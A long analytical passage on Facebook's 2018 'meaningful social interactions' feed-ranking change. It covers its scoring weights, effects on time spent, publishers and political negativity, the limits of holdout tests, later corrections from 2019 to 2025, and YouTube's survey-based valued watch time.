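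### A quarrel and a conversation

Here is what the launch points do with three invented posts, before any multipliers.

| Post | Likes | Emoji reactions | Significant comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wedding photo | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| A quarrel about politics | 20 | 10 angry | 15 | 520 |
| A friend's news of a new job | 20 | 10 love | 15 | 520 |

The quarrel and the friend's news each score 520 points, 450 of them from comments. Both easily outscore the wedding photo, though ten times as many people liked the photo. A survey asking people whether they had wanted to see each post would probably distinguish the quarrel from the other two.

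The multipliers help only in some cases. If everyone in the quarrel is a stranger, its score drops to 156, and a wedding photo with 200 likes from friends now ranks higher. But if the photo is on a celebrity's page, its likes also come from strangers, so its score drops to 60 and the quarrel leads by the same ratio as it did without the multipliers. If the people quarreling are relatives or old friends, every insult of five words or more earns full points.

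The 69,000 people in the survey may well have been right that a comment means more to most people than a like. But they were answering about the feedback they knew, in a feed that did not yet reward comments so heavily. Once Facebook ranked posts by how many comments they were likely to attract, it would select the posts that provoke the most comments, and there was no reason to expect those comments to be like the average one. Publishers and politicians could also start writing posts to attract comments.

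The rule against engagement bait covered posts that openly asked for comments, but there are many ways to get comments without asking. One reader of Berke's notes on the webinar suggested "post typos" in the margin, explaining that people hate them and "will comment like mad that you spelled something wrong".

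## What the Facebook change did to time spent, satisfaction and politics, 2018 to 2019

Zuckerberg predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook once it ranked posts by meaningful social interactions (MSI). Less than three weeks later, he announced that time spent had fallen by 50 million hours a day. This widely quoted drop came from a change made before MSI.

### The 50 million hours

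During Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, on January 31, 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that recent updates had cut time spent on Facebook by roughly 5%. Facebook had made those updates in the last quarter of 2017, when it adjusted its video recommendations and made other "quality changes". In a press release that day, Facebook (2018) singled out its decision to show fewer viral videos. NPR, in a report carried by WGBH, pointed out that the figure did not reflect the News Feed change announced in January, which Zuckerberg had described just before giving the figure.

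The loss of 50 million hours a day averaged only about two minutes for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users, out of roughly 43. Facebook also had 700,000 fewer daily users in the United States and Canada than in the previous quarter, a drop of at most 0.4%. Its chief financial officer, David Wehner, said the quality changes had contributed to this drop. Time reported that the company's shares fell about 4% on the news, although advertising revenue for the quarter was up 48% from a year earlier.

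The minutes Facebook lost were also the ones on which it earned least. Wehner explained that passive video brought in less revenue for the time people spent on it. Zuckerberg said this was because people will sit through an ad to get to something they care about, but will skip a viral video they came across if it has an ad in it. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, added that people who interact with friends and family look at more posts, which gives Facebook more places to put ads. YouTube, by contrast, had accepted lower revenue when it moved from views to watch time in 2012.

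### Use and revenue after the launch

During Facebook's *META Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), the first after MSI's launch, an analyst asked for an update on time spent, and Wehner declined to give one. He and Zuckerberg said only that some kinds of sharing had increased and passive video viewing had fallen. Revenue rose 49% from a year earlier and daily users rose 13%, but these totals are weak evidence of MSI's effect, since most of the new users were in fast-growing markets such as India, Indonesia and Vietnam.

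The internal documents that Haugen disclosed are better evidence because they draw on Facebook's own tests, but the two fullest press accounts of them disagree about whether time spent rose or fell. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, time spent on the platform had fallen, comments were declining more slowly, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Metz describes a research note of November 6, 2019, which looked back on 2018 and called MSI "beneficial for most metrics". It listed more likes and comments between users, more daily users, more revenue, and more time spent looking at the News Feed.

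The most likely explanation is that the two documents measure different things. Time on Facebook includes video watched outside the feed, such as in Watch, its separate video section. Someone who watched fewer videos and scrolled through more of their friends' posts could have spent less time on Facebook but more in the feed. The documents also cover different periods, and by the end of September 2018 Facebook had put more video back into the feed in several countries. Neither article gives the size of the change in time, so there is no public figure for how much MSI itself reduced time spent.

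That autumn, in Facebook's *META Q3 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Zuckerberg again said the company had "purposefully reduced time spent" on low-quality viral videos and news, and that interaction between people had improved. He also said that when video grew in the feed, it displaced some interaction with friends, and people told Facebook this made the experience less valuable even though they were spending more time on it.

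In India, however, showing less video reduced the number of users. Metz reports that in April 2018 Facebook found its reliance on MSI was "hurting" the number of people there who used Facebook daily on Android phones. According to the 2019 note, Facebook could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more videos. By the end of September 2018 it had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" of MSI plus "appropriate amounts of video".

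Facebook was willing to bring back some of the passive viewing Zuckerberg had promised to reduce, in places where people were otherwise leaving. This may have been the right decision for users. If people in India went to Facebook more for entertainment than for news of their friends, a metric designed around friendship would have given them a worse feed. Ethan Zuckerman suspected something similar about Myanmar. But we can't tell from the number of daily users whether people valued the videos or had just got used to watching them. Facebook based its decision on retention, and the well-being research it had cited in support of MSI seems to have had little influence.

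The gains elsewhere didn't last either. Metz reports that by early 2019 the staff in charge of ranking had decided that MSI was no longer "an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits, and that they would do better to work on how the feed ranked public content. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had complained that public content was crowding out posts from friends. The word "tactic" suggests that, at least for this team, meaningful interaction was a means of getting people to come back.

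### What people told Facebook

On the January call, an analyst asked Zuckerberg how he would know whether the change had succeeded. He replied that Facebook would measure the number of interactions that people reported as meaningful, including those that happened off Facebook, such as talking in person with someone who mattered to them about something they had seen on it. He said Facebook had checked its feed for years against answers from a panel of thousands of people, and would now ask them about interactions as well as content.

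This would have been a demanding test of MSI, and a better one than counting comments. The available results come from broader surveys and are modest. Cunningham and colleagues found several in the leaked documents. In a 2018 holdout test, MSI increased the number of users who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. If 40% of users gave that rating without MSI, 40.2% would give it with MSI, or 40.5% if the figure means percentage points.

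According to a 2019 document, even with large samples, the shift to MSI had barely significant or non-significant effects on people's satisfaction with their feed and how relevant they found it. The same was true of whether people said the feed showed them the people who were important to them. This was disappointing because Facebook had presented the change to the public as a way to see more of friends and family.

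Facebook's surveys could have missed a small improvement. According to another internal document, from 2020, measures of sentiment toward Facebook were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". But MSI was one of the largest changes Facebook ever made to its feed, and if most people had clearly preferred the result, even a noisy survey should have detected it.

Hagey and Horwitz report, however, that Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had decreased. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 0.5% gain, because asking people whether their feed has got worse compares it with what they remember, while a holdout test compares it with what other people are seeing at the same time. Users on the old feed might have been just as negative, especially that summer, when Facebook was still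 dealing with the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. The holdout test is better evidence of the effect of MSI, though it can't show whether everyone's feed was getting worse.

The average effect may have been so small because MSI combined one change that improved people's feeds with another that made them worse, and a satisfaction survey would measure only the net effect. According to Hagey and Horwitz, one internal memo said that favoring posts from close connections helped, because those posts were more trustworthy and people found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but that the extra weight on comments and reshares did more harm than this did good.

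The main public argument for MSI had been that it would improve well-being. Facebook tested this in 2018 by surveying 100,000 people, comparing those who had the recent MSI changes with a group that had gone without them for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook found no difference in general well-being.

This null result probably rules out a substantial improvement for the average user within six months, but the survey could easily have missed a slight benefit, or a large one for a small number of lonely people. If each group had 50,000 people and about half of them described themselves as happy, a gap of 0.6 percentage points would have been statistically significant. If the holdout group had only 10,000, the gap would have had to be about one point.

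The comparison with the holdout group may understate MSI's benefits. Facebook expected MSI to help people partly by getting their friends to comment more, and people in the holdout group still had friends with the new feed. If those friends commented more on everybody's posts, the holdout group would have received some of the benefit too. The comparison could likewise understate any harm from additional quarrels.

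Facebook continued to defend the change by citing well-being. In September 2021, a spokesperson said research showed that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people "than the alternative" (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). This fairly summarizes the studies Facebook had relied on in 2017, but those studies were about talking to friends, while the survey of 100,000 people was about the feed.

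### "Pressure to make bad content"

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. Hagey and Horwitz report that his main example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. At the launch weights, the comments would have been worth up to 144,000 points even if all the commenters were strangers to one another.

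BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care struggled to find an audience. According to Peretti, "fad/junky science", gross images and "extremely disturbing news" did well. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform" and that MSI wasn't rewarding posts that led to meaningful interactions.

BuzzFeed had built its business on Facebook traffic, so Peretti was not neutral, but Facebook's own staff took his complaint seriously. Metz describes a memo from that November titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" Its author found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks on the link when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and websites. This doesn't prove that the comments caused the clicks, because a provocative headline will attract both. Either way, a publisher gets more traffic from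 articles that make people angry, and the author expected some publishers to choose to profit from this "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

The memo also made a commercial case for action. Its author compared the feed to fast food, which people had learned to associate with obesity, and thought Facebook could not keep serving it indefinitely. Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar warning about visitors who eventually quit. The memo's argument is about retention, so it would lose its force if people kept coming back.

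Most publishers were meanwhile losing readers. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from the data firm Comscore comparing traffic in the first half of 2018 with the previous six months. Traffic fell 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at the right-wing site Breitbart and 53% at Topix, which ran local community forums. Topix's former chief executive said that Facebook had been its main source of traffic. The figures count visitors from all sources, not just Facebook, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without MSI. The declines are consistent with what Facebook had told publishers to expect.

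Facebook had also announced that it would favor local news, but Pete Brown of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that 11 of 13 regional metropolitan papers had fewer interactions per post in the nine weeks after that change than in the two years before (Owen, 2018, Nieman Lab).

Falling traffic worsened the pressure that Peretti described. Posts that start quarrels spread further than posts about self-care, and a publisher that has just lost an eighth of its traffic will find that harder to ignore than one with plenty of readers.

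### Parties that turned negative

Political parties told Facebook much the same thing. In April 2019, two of its researchers wrote an internal report after a trip to several European countries. According to Metz, parties there claimed that the 2018 change had altered politics "for the worse". They said engagement with their positive posts and policy posts had dropped dramatically, so they were posting far more negative material.

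The report's best-known example is from Poland, where one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to ones that did better on the platform.

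This evidence is important because the parties were admitting to something unflattering, but it has obvious weaknesses. The 80% is one team's estimate of its own output, the researchers didn't name the party, and politicians who campaign negatively have good reason to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017. But insults would probably have increased during a constitutional crisis under any ranking formula.

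One Facebook employee who read the report thought the effects went beyond political parties. "I have seen the effect this has had on my mother," the employee wrote, saying she had become polarized. This is a claim about induced preference change, or something very close to it. The surveys of satisfaction and well-being couldn't have tested it, because a person can become more hostile to the other side while staying just as happy and as pleased with their feed.

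### Why Facebook's tests missed this

Facebook randomly assigned users to the old feed or the new one, but both groups' feeds had to draw on the same sources, including BuzzFeed and Polish politicians. When a party publishes more attacks, people in the holdout group, who kept the old feed, see more attacks too, because the old formula can only rank the posts that exist.

A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the old formula shows positive and negative posts in the proportions parties write them, while the new one makes a negative post twice as likely to appear as a positive one. At first half of all posts are negative, but after the parties adapt, the share rises to 80%.

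| | Negative posts in the old feed | Negative posts in the new feed | Difference a test would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before parties adapt | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| After parties adapt | 80% | 89% | 9 points |

The negative share of a typical feed has risen 39 points, from 50% to 89%. The holdout test measures 17 points at the start and 9 at the end, so a team that ran it for a year would conclude that a modest problem was going away. A longer test is more misleading than a short one here, the reverse of what happened with YouTube's tabloid videos.

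Cunningham and colleagues say that publishers report being sensitive to ranking changes in ways that experiments on individual users do not capture. They therefore warn against reading null results on well-being or polarization as proof that platforms have no effect on either. The same caution applies to the survey of 100,000 people. If MSI had made public debate on Facebook more unpleasant for everyone, both groups would have been affected, and their answers could still have matched.

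To measure effects of this kind, a platform would have to change the feed for whole countries or regions and compare what publishers and parties there wrote. The 11 countries that Facebook singled out for a different mix of MSI and video offered a rough chance to do this. Facebook did not choose them at random, so the comparison would have been imperfect, but it could have shown whether parties became less negative where MSI counted for less.

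### Checking the story from outside

Researchers outside Facebook have had to work with public posts and the reactions to them. The analytics firm Sotrender examined the pages of Poland's major parties for the Washington Post, whose report Stars and Stripes (2021) carried. Sotrender found that posts with many shares were more likely to be negative after 2018, having been more mixed before.

The parties' own posts fit the story less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power. The governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. That doesn't disprove the 80% estimate, since Sotrender looked only at official pages and the rougher campaigning often happened elsewhere. Law and Justice, for example, kept its rhetoric against LGBT "ideology" off its main account. The analysis is stronger evidence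 that audiences rewarded negative posts than that parties responded by writing them.

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, tracked reactions, comments and shares on the pages of more than a thousand local parties in the United States. They gave the following totals for shares in an interview with Kissell (2022), *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*.

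| Posts by | Shares, January to June 2018 | Shares, January to June 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Republican parties | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11-fold |
| Local Democratic parties | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6-fold |

Republicans went from getting far fewer shares than Democrats to getting more than twice as many, although Democrats posted more often. The researchers used a changepoint model, which estimates when a trend breaks, and dated the break to the fall of 2018. They said they couldn't tell what had caused it without access to Facebook's algorithm.

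Meta disputed that its 2018 algorithm change had helped Republican groups. In Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, a spokesperson called the idea "implausible" because the change, known as Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), had reduced public content in the feed, including content from political parties. The company thought a divisive election season was a better explanation.

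Meta's strongest point is the timing, since MSI launched in January and the jump came in the fall, around the midterm elections. But Zuckerberg had told investors to expect a series of changes over the year, so a later adjustment could have caused it. The researchers also found no such jump on Twitter, where the same parties were fighting the same elections. Twitter's users may differ from Facebook's, but the comparison makes the elections alone a less convincing explanation.

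Meta's argument about public content is weaker than it looks, because MSI could have reduced the number of political posts in people's feeds while also changing which ones appeared. The Western Journal's *New Study Shows Congress Hit Hard After Facebook Algorithm Change* found that interaction rates fell in the early months by 37% for Republican members of Congress and 27% for Democrats. The Western Journal is a conservative outlet with an interest in such a result, so its figures need some caution, but they are consistent with the direction Meta described. If both sets of numbers are right, Republican politicians lost more than Democrats at first and local Republican parties gained far more later, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account of MSI favoring one party.

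For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) asked 1,115 American users which pages and groups they followed, and collected more than 193 million posts from a sample of these, covering 2012 to 2023. About 18% of what these users could have seen was political. The political share rose sharply with the 2018 update because the amount of non-political content shrank. To take invented numbers, if a person's pages produce 18 political posts and 82 others, and the others fall to 50, the political share rises from 18% to 26%.

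Zaman and colleagues present this as a loss of visibility for non-political posts. But they collected the posts available from the sources people followed, not the feeds Facebook showed those people, so their finding may reflect what pages published more than what people saw. That would make it relevant to Peretti's complaint, since the people running a page about animals have less reason to keep posting if nobody sees it any more.

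In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) used data that Facebook had released to researchers on American users' engagement with 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. They tracked the gap between the average political leaning of the sites liberals engaged with and that of the sites conservatives engaged with, as well as the sites' quality as rated by experts. They found two major shifts, which they relate to two updates of the News Feed, including the one in 2018. In both shifts, the gap widened and the average quality of the news fell. Engagement rose in the first and dropped in the second, so the amount of engagement was a poor guide to changes in the news people read.

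None of these studies has a control group, and American politics changed a great deal between 2017 and 2020. The studies also measure posts and clicks, which can change even when what people want or believe does not. A conservative who shares more Republican posts in 2019 than in 2018 may just be seeing more of them.

When the internal documents came out in 2021, Facebook responded to the broader accusation that it was the main cause of political division. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. His colleague Dani Lever argued that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarization, polarization would be increasing wherever Facebook was popular, and that it wasn't.

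Both are good arguments against blaming Facebook for polarization in general, but the parties' complaint was narrower. They said that from 2018 they got less attention for policy and more for attacks, and that they had campaigned accordingly. Parties in a country that has been divided for decades can still become nastier online in a particular year because attacks get them more attention in the feed. Lars Backstrom, the Facebook vice president in charge of ranking the feed, came closer to conceding this. He told Hagey and Horwitz that, "like any optimization," people would exploit it in some ways.

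## How Facebook corrected its formula, 2019 to 2025

Facebook made its integrity team responsible for catching this kind of exploitation. The team's data scientists worked on the quality and trustworthiness of posts, and from 2019 they proposed a series of corrections to the meaningful social interactions (MSI) formula. The documents Haugen disclosed often record how a correction affected both people's feeds and their use of Facebook, so they give a fair idea of how much engagement the company would give up for a better feed.

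### Ranking a post by what other people will do with it

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which Hagey and Horwitz describe as posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. If Ana posts a rumor and her friend Ben reshares it, Ben's friend Carla, who isn't connected to Ana, sees a deep reshare. The data scientist worried that harmful posts could spread this way before Facebook caught them.

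His colleagues later found that part of the ranking formula, downstream MSI, was encouraging these chains. The rest of the formula predicts what Juan, the engineers' imaginary user, will do with a post. Downstream MSI predicts what other people will do with it after him. If the system calculates that people are likely to comment on the post or share it as it passes along a chain of reshares, it moves the post up in Juan's feed. In simplified form, the score becomes:

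score = points expected from Juan + P(Juan reshares) × points expected further down the chain

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Post | Points expected from Juan | Chance that Juan reshares | Points down the chain if he does | Score with downstream MSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's hiking photo | 1.5 | 0.1% | 20 | 1.52 |
| A rumor about a vaccine | 1.0 | 2% | 60 | 2.20 |

The photo should rank first based on how Juan himself is likely to respond. Downstream MSI ranks the rumor well above the photo because his friends and their friends would probably argue about it. That ranking has very little to do with what Juan values, and it makes sense only if the aim is to increase total interaction on Facebook.

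In early tests, the integrity team found that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content. ("Civic" is Facebook's word for posts about politics and social issues.) Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020.

That fix works only if software can recognize a civic post. In *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook note, a team working on societal violence pointed out that the civic classifier missed many civic posts in countries at risk of unrest. The team planned a month-long test in those countries on 4% of users, with a quarter of them as a control group. It would test three remedies: slowing posts that were moving quickly down a chain, demoting posts two or more reshares from the original, and removing downstream MSI for shares from all posts, not just civic ones. The team thought these remedies "more defensible"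 than judging individual posts. It planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as MSI and sessions.

Anna Stepanov, who led work on these problems, brought Zuckerberg the idea of a wider change. She wrote in an April 2020 memo, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." She added that he was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

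Zuckerberg's condition was awkward because downstream MSI was in the formula to raise MSI. Removing it would almost certainly lower MSI, and some of the lost comments would come from the quarrels the team hoped to prevent. The decision depended on how large a loss Zuckerberg would consider material.

### Anger from five points to zero

The integrity team also targeted the angry reaction, which counted as much as five likes when MSI launched. Merrill and Oremus trace how its weight changed.

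| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From about the end of September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

By 2019 Facebook's data scientists knew that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts. Their research that year also showed that political figures were exploiting angry reactions. In July some staff proposed giving several types of reaction the same weight as a like, or no weight. The proposal required executives to be "comfortable with the principle of different values for different reaction types", and the company decided at the last minute not to apply it worldwide.

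There was a reasonable case for caution. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another said posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Facebook finally acted after further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. This finding was relevant to MSI's original purpose, because the launch survey had asked what feedback people found meaningful to receive. Public relations also influenced the decision. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which staff chose between weights of 0 and 0.5 after asking the communications department which was more "externally defendable".

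After Facebook cut the weight to zero, users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off after all. Their figures suggest that this was because angry reactions contributed little to the total points. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so at 1.5 points each, angry reactions earned about 1% as many points as likes, before any multipliers. But the finding only covers the last step, from 1.5 to 0. Facebook had already removed most of the weight by then, and the documents don't show how a cut from 5 to 0 would have affected activity in 2018.

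The change also did little to lower the scores of quarrels. The political quarrel in the earlier example scored 520 points at the launch weights. Setting only the anger weight to zero lowers its score to 470, still more than twice the wedding photo's 200, because its 15 significant comments contribute 450 points. The friend's news of a new job, which has 10 love reactions instead of angry ones, scores 520 at the launch weight for love and 490 at the new one. The quarrel would fall below the wedding photo only if a significant comment were worth less than 12 points, which would also cut the friend's news from 520 points to below 250.

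Facebook did stop counting deleted comments and comments of a single character. An insult of five words still counted in full.

Changing the weights had one advantage over Facebook's usual remedy of multiplying a bad post's score by a fraction, which could fail when the score was very high. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and a post with that score would still be at the top of anyone's feed after its score was halved. An employee called it a "scary thought" that civic demotions were "not working."

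### "Worth your time" and "bad for the world"

In 2019, Facebook added a survey question about individual posts, "Is this post worth your time?" According to Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Facebook mostly collected answers outside the moment when people first reacted to a post, and used them to move similar posts up or down.

In 2020 Facebook tested using predicted answers to this question to rank political posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. The company seems to have adopted the change, since *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, indexes a leaked announcement labeled as the launch of "worth your time" ranking for civic posts.

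This result is better than one would expect from YouTube, where people who watched hoaxes were satisfied with them. Facebook hadn't asked its users whether the posts were true. Probably many of them had commented on rumors they would rather not have seen, and their survey answers reflected this. Fifteen days is too short to show whether they came to believe fewer false things or became less interested in rumors.

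Facebook also asked whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Someone can enjoy a cruel joke about a politician and still think it is bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, were more likely than average to be rated "bad for the world".

Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe what Facebook did with this finding. Its engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. People saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote, "which motivated us to try a different approach." In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time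 spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

It is unclear how far Facebook meant the question to measure what people value. An internal document described the question's purpose as supporting models that would demote unwanted content, and Cunningham and colleagues mention a claim by former employees that Facebook chose it because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. They also point out that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision. The answers are still real, but if Facebook chose the question because of that correlation, it is unsurprising that they agree with its own view of misinformation.

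In spring 2021 Gupta announced tests of more survey questions, including which topics people wanted to see more or less often and which posts they found inspirational. She wrote that a quotation about community might lead someone to volunteer, and a photo of a national park might get someone to spend more time in nature. Like YouTube's Goodrow with his jazz videos, she presented influence on people as a benefit. A feed that ranks posts by how much they inspire people is plainly meant to affect what they do, even if few would object to more volunteering.

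### Fewer filters and an easier "no"

Facebook had evidence that a loss of activity in an early test might not last. Users in its "minimal integrity holdout", whose feeds had fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts, saw about 0.4% more posts than other users after a month but were less active after two years. Merrill and Oremus describe what appears to be the same experiment and report that the group got more misinformation, low-quality posts and "sexual/shocking" content.

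So the quality terms eventually produced a net gain, though its size isn't public. The one-month figure comes from an internal document, while Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a 2023 book by Horwitz.

The strong "bad for the world" demotion might also have won back the sessions it lost if Facebook had waited, but this is less clear than it was for clickbait. Clickbait disappoints people, who can learn to stop clicking and eventually to stop visiting. A post that makes people furious with the other party may be bad for the world and still bring them back every day for years. Facebook could have tested this by keeping a small group of users on the stronger version, with very little effect on its total sessions.

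Another test used signs that people disliked a post, such as tapping the X in its corner to hide it. People gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. Facebook built a model from these signals to predict whether a given person would dislike a given post, and used its predictions in ranking. Compared with the control group, answers to the "worth your time" question improved by 3.3%, and answers on whether the feed led to useful political discussions improved by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%.

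These are large effects by Facebook's standards. MSI had increased the number of highly satisfied users by only 0.5%, although those users were rating Facebook as a whole, and that opinion is harder to change than an opinion of particular posts. Cunningham and colleagues date the analysis to 2022, but they cite the Facebook Papers, which had reached Congress and journalists by the fall of 2021, so the test is probably older. Facebook gave everyone a more prominent X in September 2021.

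### What Facebook would give up

Of the 2020 corrections whose effect on use is public, Facebook adopted only the zero weight for anger and the weaker "bad for the world" demotion, neither of which reduced use. The stronger demotion reduced sessions, and the team abandoned it. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. His statement is compatible with the record, because an effect on sessions can be decisive without being the only consideration.

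A fix could also fail even when staff did not expect it to reduce engagement. TIME describes a proposal to act against "manufactured virality", in which pages gain reach by resharing other people's material. These pages accounted for nearly two-thirds of the misinformation from pages but less than a fifth of all page views. Staff told Zuckerberg that acting against them would not reduce daily log-ins or likes on other posts, but he appeared to discourage further research.

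Politics sometimes got in the way of these corrections. Facebook's engineers had built a tool to demote "hate bait", posts that follow the rules but attract many hateful comments. Two people told Roose and colleagues that the policy team restricted it to groups because on pages it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed this, saying that a publisher could be punished unfairly for its followers' comments and that opponents could get a page demoted by filling it with abuse.

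After the US election in November 2020, Zuckerberg approved giving more weight to Facebook's "news ecosystem quality" score, which rates the quality of publishers' journalism. CNN, NPR and The New York Times became more visible, and partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen said Facebook had never planned to make it permanent, and in December the company confirmed that it had rolled the change back, Deccan Herald reported.

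### Less politics, and then more again

Facebook accepted a drop in usage in 2021, when it changed how it ranked political posts. Three weeks after the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, Zuckerberg told investors that people didn't want "politics and fighting to take over" their experience. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) reports that in February Facebook began reducing political content for a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States. Its August update announced that Facebook was putting "less emphasis" on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback.

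Facebook removed those two predictions from the ranking of civic posts altogether, rather than just giving them "less emphasis", according to a January 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible*. This went further than the downstream MSI change of 2020, which only affected predictions about people further down the chain. Facebook went ahead even though people used it less as a result.

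The loss of activity was probably easier to accept because political posts were a small part of the feed. Around the 2020 election, they made up 6% of what people saw. If they drew about as much activity as other posts, losing a tenth of that activity and none elsewhere would have reduced Facebook's total by 0.6%. Making the same change for all posts would have risked a much larger loss.

Late in 2021 Zuckerberg and the board went further by telling staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Views of high-quality news publishers fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, apparently because established publishers cover more of the sensitive topics. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* puts the drop for outlets such as CNN and Fox News at 40 to 60%. Complaints about misinformation rose, and people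 donated less through Facebook's fundraisers. An internal analysis concluded that the approach would make Facebook seem less political only at a "high and inefficient cost", and Zuckerberg dropped it by the end of June 2022.

Facebook had also misread what people were asking for. An internal presentation warned that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, but disliked the divisiveness and misinformation in it. Stated preferences are often misread this way. Someone tired of an uncle's rants may say in a survey that they want less politics, and then miss the news about their local school board. The percentage of American users who thought Facebook had a negative effect on politics also stayed at around 60%. That figure measures Facebook's reputation and doesn't show whether users' own political views had become more or less hostile.

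In July 2022 Facebook applied the milder policy worldwide, giving less weight to comments and shares. In surveys, people who had tried it said they saw less content they didn't find valuable. By April 2023, when ranking political content, the company was giving more weight to predictions of what people would call informative, meaningful or worth their time. Political content fell to less than 3% of views, according to the Journal's figures quoted by Social Media Today.

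Facebook changed its policy on political posts on January 7, 2025. According to Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, it now treats them "more like other types of content" and recommends some from accounts that people don't follow. Users can choose to see less politics in their settings, though few people use such controls. Meta says it doesn't want to get between people and posts they may find valuable. It hasn't said whether a predicted comment once again moves a political post up the feed.

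## How a few survey answers become a ranking signal, 2019 to 2026

Platforms that rank by surveys, as Facebook did with its "worth your time" question, rely almost entirely on predicted answers. Google researchers have published the most detail about how the predictions work, mainly for YouTube, which uses them to estimate valued watch time.

### From five stars to valued minutes

In YouTube's 2021 post, Goodrow explains how the company measures valued watch time. It asks some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, then asks why they chose that rating. Viewers who give four or five stars, for example, are asked whether the video was inspirational or meaningful. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as valued, and both ratings count equally.

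Most viewers never rate a given video, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it has and uses it to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data, but this only shows whether the model works for the kind of people who answer surveys.

YouTube has not published the formula that turns these predictions into a ranking. Its definition suggests a simple version:

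expected valued minutes = expected minutes watched × P(four or five stars)

Here are two videos with invented numbers.

| Video | Minutes watched | Chance of four or five stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity compilation | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Repair tutorial | 7 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The compilation ranks first by watch time, but the tutorial ranks first by valued watch time. The tutorial would stay ahead on that measure as long as its chance of a high rating was above about 0.43.

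Survey answers also help YouTube interpret what people do. Goodrow gives the example of a viewer who shares every video they watch, including those they rate one or two stars. YouTube puts little weight on that viewer's shares.

### Engagement and satisfaction in one model

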